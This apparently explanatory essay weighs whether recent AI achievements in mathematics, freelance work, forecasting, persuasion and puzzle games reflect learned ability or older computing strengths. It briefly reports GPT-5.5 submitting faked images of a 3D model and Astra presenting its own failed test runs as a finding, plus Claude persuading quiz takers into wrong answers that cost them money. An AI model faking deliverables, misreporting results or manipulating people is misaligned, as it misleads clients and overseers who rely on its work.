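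Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Torres describes months of repeated work by Alpöge with Claude. The timeline that Mowshowitz cites runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line. Some of the pruning therefore came from Alpöge and some from earlier results, so the proof is not a clean test of whether a model can prune a deep search tree alone.

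Most of the original proof was unnecessary, so its length isn't good evidence of brute force. Alpöge said that a written version ran to 60,000 pages, after first giving a figure of more than 250,000 as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the new length as 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. Even the readable edition is less than 2 per cent as long as the original.

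It is too early to say whether the proof's method meets Gowers's standard of being surprising at first and natural in hindsight. Tao wrote on the day of the announcement that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. That suggests it recombines existing work on a huge scale, although a new idea may connect the parts. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". The number theorist Rubinstein used AI to write a 265-page guide within two days, but that draft took 13 of the statements it needed from the Lean proof without proving them.

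### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that depended much less on human guidance. In its release, Anthropic credited an internal Claude model with the work, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

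The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform points while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space that the operator never moves points out of. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay where they are, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Points in an invariant subspace can also move, as long as they stay inside it. One operator on infinite lists of numbers shifts each entry one place along and puts a zero at the front. Lists that begin with zero still begin with zero afterwards, so they form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with ordinary lengths and angles, has an invariant subspace if it stretches distances by a limited amount.

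The answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples on other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, but those spaces lack the geometry of a Hilbert space. *Go Check Yourself* describes the new counterexample as a stack of small shifting blocks. Shifts are among the most familiar operators, so at least the components were not new.

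The invariant subspace result is harder to attribute to brute force than the Jacobian counterexample. A computer can check a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture almost instantly. For the invariant subspace problem, every operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has an invariant subspace, so a program that tested finite approximations would always find one, even if the full operator had none. Claude needed an argument about infinitely many dimensions, which leaves much less room for the kind of search that computers did before 2022. Claude could still have tried many arguments, and little is publicly known about how many attempts or how much computing the result took.

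### Deep Blue or Move 37

Mathematicians have compared these results to achievements by two game-playing machines. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, the AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that surprised experts. Buckmaster and Yates were probably thinking more about machines overtaking people than about how the machines did it. But Deep Blue searched with rules people had written, while AlphaGo searched far less and used judgement it had learned.

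The comparison with Deep Blue fits because AI attempts a large number of problems and solves a small share of them, often with methods that experts recognise. In October, OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of its problems. Readers see only the attempts that worked, and a mathematician who could attempt thousands of problems and published one result for every ten would also look brilliant. The unit distance result depended on what Gowers called "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", and the Riemann proof seems to use much more of it.

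The selection of problems that are easy for AI explains the Riemann hypothesis result less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the famous problems AI solved earlier might have been ones that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of very advanced AI, and a week before the announcement forecasters expected a proof around 2035. The comparison with AlphaGo also fits Claude's suggestion of a chain with √*X* links and the small number of commands it ran in August.

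In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection, that a proof should give people insight and understanding, and AI's proofs have not done so. This matters a great deal to mathematicians, but how clear or elegant a proof is doesn't settle whether the model found it through a series of good judgements or after many failed attempts.

Records of the model's attempts at the October problems it didn't solve would be better evidence, because they could show which approaches it dropped and how soon. If it usually abandoned bad ideas after a few steps, it would have some of the "nose" that Gowers found missing in August. If it followed most of them to the end, speed would explain more of its successes.

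## AI compared with people who have ordinary computers

The mathematicians whose open problems AI solved in 2026 also had computers. They could run algebra programs, search the literature and store their notes, and most other professionals have similar tools. If a model still beats someone with these tools, its lead must come from something other than the calculation, storage and search available to that person. One of the five tests of the two views therefore gives the person an ordinary computer.

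A professional with a laptop is harder for AI to outperform than the older programs in Manso and colleagues' survey, because the professional can choose a program, notice when its output looks wrong and try another.

### The slow link between a person and a computer

The main objection to this test is that a person with a computer still can't work at the computer's speed. A person has to type each question and read each answer, while an AI agent sends text straight to a program and gets text back. Suppose a job needs 300 short searches or calculations, each depending on the one before. If a person takes 15 seconds to type each request and 15 seconds to read each result, the job takes two and a half hours. An agent that writes 60 tokens per request, at 60 tokens a second, needs about five minutes plus the time the programs take to run.

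Better keyboards and screens wouldn't help people much. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in vastly more. Ordinary programs, however, have exchanged data at high speed for decades. So if an AI outperforms a person with the same software only because its connection to that software is faster, its lead supports the view that AI's advantages come mainly from what computers could already do before 2022.

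The objection matters most when time is short or a job needs many exchanges. In RE-Bench, for example, the agents were ahead when both sides had two hours, but the experts were well ahead when both had 32. The objection matters less for the work on the zeros of the zeta function, where each of the 60 copies of Claude ran only about 40 commands, which a person could type in an afternoon.

A person's slow connection to a computer can still affect the quality of their work. They may drop a promising idea because it would take a month to check, or forget the third result by the time they see the two-hundredth. But if a person has plenty of time and the model's work is still better, the model's learned ability is a more likely explanation than its faster connection to the computer.

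### From six freelance projects to 99

Freelance work is a good test of such a lead, because professionals use the normal software of their trade and take as long as the job needs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents projects that paid professionals had already completed. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, 3D modelling, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

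An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The scores in between come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column converts each score into a number of projects, assuming that the score covers all 240.

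| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | About 50 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

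In the July tests, every agent had 24 hours, the same kind of graphics processor and tools for operating a computer. Each also worked with a second agent that played a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending faulty work back. Fable 5 still completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. Both could use the same ordinary software, so it can't explain the gap, and the most obvious remaining difference is what the models had learned.

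However, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, because its tokens cost more. Fable 5.2 also tends to do more work per task than its rivals. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that, on a different set of tests, it produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the model is worth its price only at high effort.

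Extra work could explain the whole gap if an agent could recognise which of its attempts was good enough. If every project were equally hard and attempts were independent, an agent with a 21 per cent success rate would need only about 2.3 attempts per project to reach 41 per cent. But in July AI models were bad at judging such work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI models in place of human evaluators, the models overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of its 3D model, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

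Extra work probably explains some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models. It explains the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent much less well, because achieving that through repeated attempts would take about 21 independent attempts per project and a reliable way to choose among them. 新智元 notes that, unlike in programming, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for the agents. This suggests that agents usually failed because they lacked a particular skill rather than because there was too much to do.

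### Cheaper before better

Even a score of 41.3 per cent doesn't show that AI does better work than professionals. It means that Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as the professionals' on 41.3 per cent of the 240 projects and worse on the rest. A client who had to give all the projects to one or the other would get better results from the professionals.

Any advantage on this set of projects must therefore be in cost and time. The projects were worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder, or an average of $600 each. If an agent spent $150 on every project, the most that Fable 5 could spend in July, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at Fable 5's success rate, more than the average professional's price. At Fable 5.2's rate, it would cost about $360. Somebody also has to check which projects are acceptable, and the agents may succeed more often on the cheaper ones, so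 the real saving could be much smaller.

Agents were already fast in July, but on these assumptions they became cheaper than professionals only when they succeeded more often. Their cost advantage therefore depends on improved skill, although an advantage in cost seems to favour the view that AI's advantages come mainly from what computers could already do before 2022.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, got a similar result with its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards employees have to meet. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of them on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the next versions also fell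 short.

Most of the mistakes were errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of its test runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Working faster would not have prevented this. Fable saw many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graphic where a staff designer made a simple chart. However, Fable usually gets basic charts right at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped basic charts from the test, and Epoch now partly automates them.

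Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed, and judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The remaining gaps are harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

### Why chess may mislead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect that AI will rarely get far ahead of well-equipped people. They point out that human brains have hardly changed since prehistoric times, while human power over the environment has grown enormously. That growth came from knowledge and tools, so it makes little sense to compare AI with a person who has neither.

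Narayanan and Kapoor think chess gives people the wrong idea about AI, because few real tasks are like it. Chess players have to calculate in their heads, so biology limits them severely and a machine can far outperform them. Many other tasks involve a lot of chance, which leaves some error that nobody can remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

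If they are right, AI's largest leads will be on tasks where speed and memory matter most, much as the older-abilities view implies.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that they saw little reason to think the best possible performance is only slightly above the best human performance. The history of forecasting gives some support to this. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts' political forecasts were often hardly better than chance. His later tournaments found amateur "superforecasters" who did much better, so the experts' accuracy was not the limit.

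Mathematics is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Mathematicians have computers and can spend decades on a problem, yet AI has proved theorems that they could not. A defender could answer that mathematics resembles chess, because a mathematician can try only a limited number of ideas in a lifetime.

### Forecasting which ventures would raise money

To test forecasting fairly, researchers need events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, because a model may have read about older ones. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended.

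The models compared each of the 30 projects with every other and predicted which would raise more money. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. Csaszar and colleagues also recruited 346 managers, who made the same kind of comparison from the same information, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects. After fundraising closed, the researchers compared each predicted ranking with the real one using a rank correlation, in which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

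| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| People | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| Several leading models | Above 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |

Gemini put about 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human forecaster and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Neither pooling many forecasts nor combining people with models closed the gap. Gemini's result shows that the people were not close to whatever limit chance imposes on accuracy.

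This tournament differs somewhat from the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It involved Kickstarter campaigns rather than elections, and the managers weren't trained forecasters. The three investors also had to work without any technology, so the tournament compared AI with unaided experts instead of experts with computers. The sample of thirty projects was also small.

Csaszar and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might forecast better than a person, and only some of them involve learned ability. A model can weigh far more factors at once. It has also learned from a huge number of earlier cases, which may teach it which factors matter. And it is consistent, while a person often gives different answers to the same question on different days. Formulas have long had this consistency, and in 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple statistical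 rules predicted people's behaviour about as well as clinicians did, or better. Finding out how much of Gemini's lead was new would require comparing its forecasts with those of a formula fitted to past Kickstarter campaigns, which an analyst with a spreadsheet could have built long before 2022.

Superforecasters are stronger opponents. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of models on real questions. Forecasters are graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they give and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would draw level around November 2026, but it did so by extending a trend line.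 The prediction had held up to that point on the question that Narayanan and Kapoor actually asked, but the gap was closing.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to people. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz while another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. The model persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, whether arguing for right or wrong answers, and its arguments for wrong answers reduced the quiz takers' earnings.

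That is a small example of persuading people against their own interests. However, the persuaders were ordinary participants, while the prediction was about trained people, and getting someone to give up a few cents on a trivia question is much easier than getting them to hand over their savings.

In a much larger study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Additional training for persuasion made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, so part of their persuasiveness was clearly learned. But a human campaigner with a search engine could find the same facts, though not in the few seconds before the next reply. The slow link between person and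 computer matters a great deal in a live conversation, and some of the models' advantage probably comes from not having it.

### Games without instructions

A model's stored knowledge should help least on a task that nobody has described before. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, is meant to provide such tasks. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few possible actions. Later levels add new rules to the ones the player has already worked out. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on these games with OpenAI's own software and 62.7 per cent with a standard set-up.

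The designers kept only games that people could solve without any training, so the human benchmark is 100 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. OpenAI described the test as saturated when it launched Astra.

This progress is hard to attribute to brute search because the scoring penalises extra actions. A level's score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a strong human player's first attempt, and the ratio is squared. If the person needed 20 actions, a model that needs 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 200 gets 1 per cent. A program that tried every possible action would finish some levels but score almost nothing. If Astra completed every level equally efficiently, its score of 62.7 per cent would mean it took only about 26 per cent more actions than the human benchmark.

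But ARC-AGI-3's score counts only actions in the game, so it limits how much a player can search by acting but not how much a model can search in its reasoning. A model can write thousands of tokens before each move, or build a copy of the game in code and try out moves there. A person with a laptop and enough time could do the same, although few would bother for a puzzle that takes minutes. Working out the rules well enough to simulate the game would still be a learned ability.

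Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people learn less about machine thinking from scores like these than they assume. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works differently from human minds, and argues that researchers lack good methods for measuring it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer either.

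Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof the right number of times. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse had been watching for tiny, unintended movements that people made when the taps reached the right number. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this, because Hans would have kept answering correctly.

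In 2025 a team led by Claas Beger, which included Mitchell, looked for something similar in AI models. The team gave the models simple puzzles in the style of an earlier ARC test and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles came as text, some models matched or beat people's accuracy, but the models' rules were more often shortcuts that fit the examples rather than the intended idea. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though some of the models' rules were right even when their answers were wrong. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the intended ideas on text and underestimate it on images.

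Mitchell's objection matters more for explaining why a model wins than for establishing who wins. Several methods could produce the same high score, and a shortcut that works on new games is still useful. ARC-AGI-3 makes some shortcuts harder by requiring a player to act on its understanding over many steps, but Astra's score of 62.7 per cent does not show how it represents the rules.

### Questions that people still answer better

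Researchers can also look for questions that people get right and models get wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions related to supervising AI, such as whether a message is deceptive or an instruction is unsafe. Three people answered each question without AI help, and the team used their most common answer. Most of the 416 raters had no special expertise. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was well behind the leading models by October 2026.

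People got 62.5 per cent of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3 per cent, but they often failed on different questions. Only the people were right on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent. These two shares would be smaller in everyday use, because Shi and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for both.

On one set of factual questions that required a web search, Sonnet scored 81.2 per cent and people scored 80.4 per cent. Both used web search, which predates 2022, and they did about equally well. The clearest differences were on questions of judgement. The table counts the questions that only one side got right.

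| Kind of question | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe household tasks that a robot should refuse | 48 | 2 |
| Safe household tasks that it should carry out | 1 | 15 |
| Honest reports in an insider-trading scenario | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive reports in the same scenario | 0 | 4 |
| Which of two nearly identical replies a user preferred | 42 | 25 |
| Which of two clearly different replies a user preferred | 28 | 75 |

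Differences in caution explain part of this. People refused more household tasks, so they caught more of the dangerous ones but also turned down more safe ones. Sonnet was quicker to suspect deception, so it caught the four lies that people missed but also flagged many honest reports as deceptive. Still, people did much better overall on both the household tasks and the insider-trading reports, where fast calculation and a large memory would help little. A more capable model might remove these gaps, as later models did on the freelance projects.

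People lost some of this advantage when they worked with AI. When Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, people's accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent.
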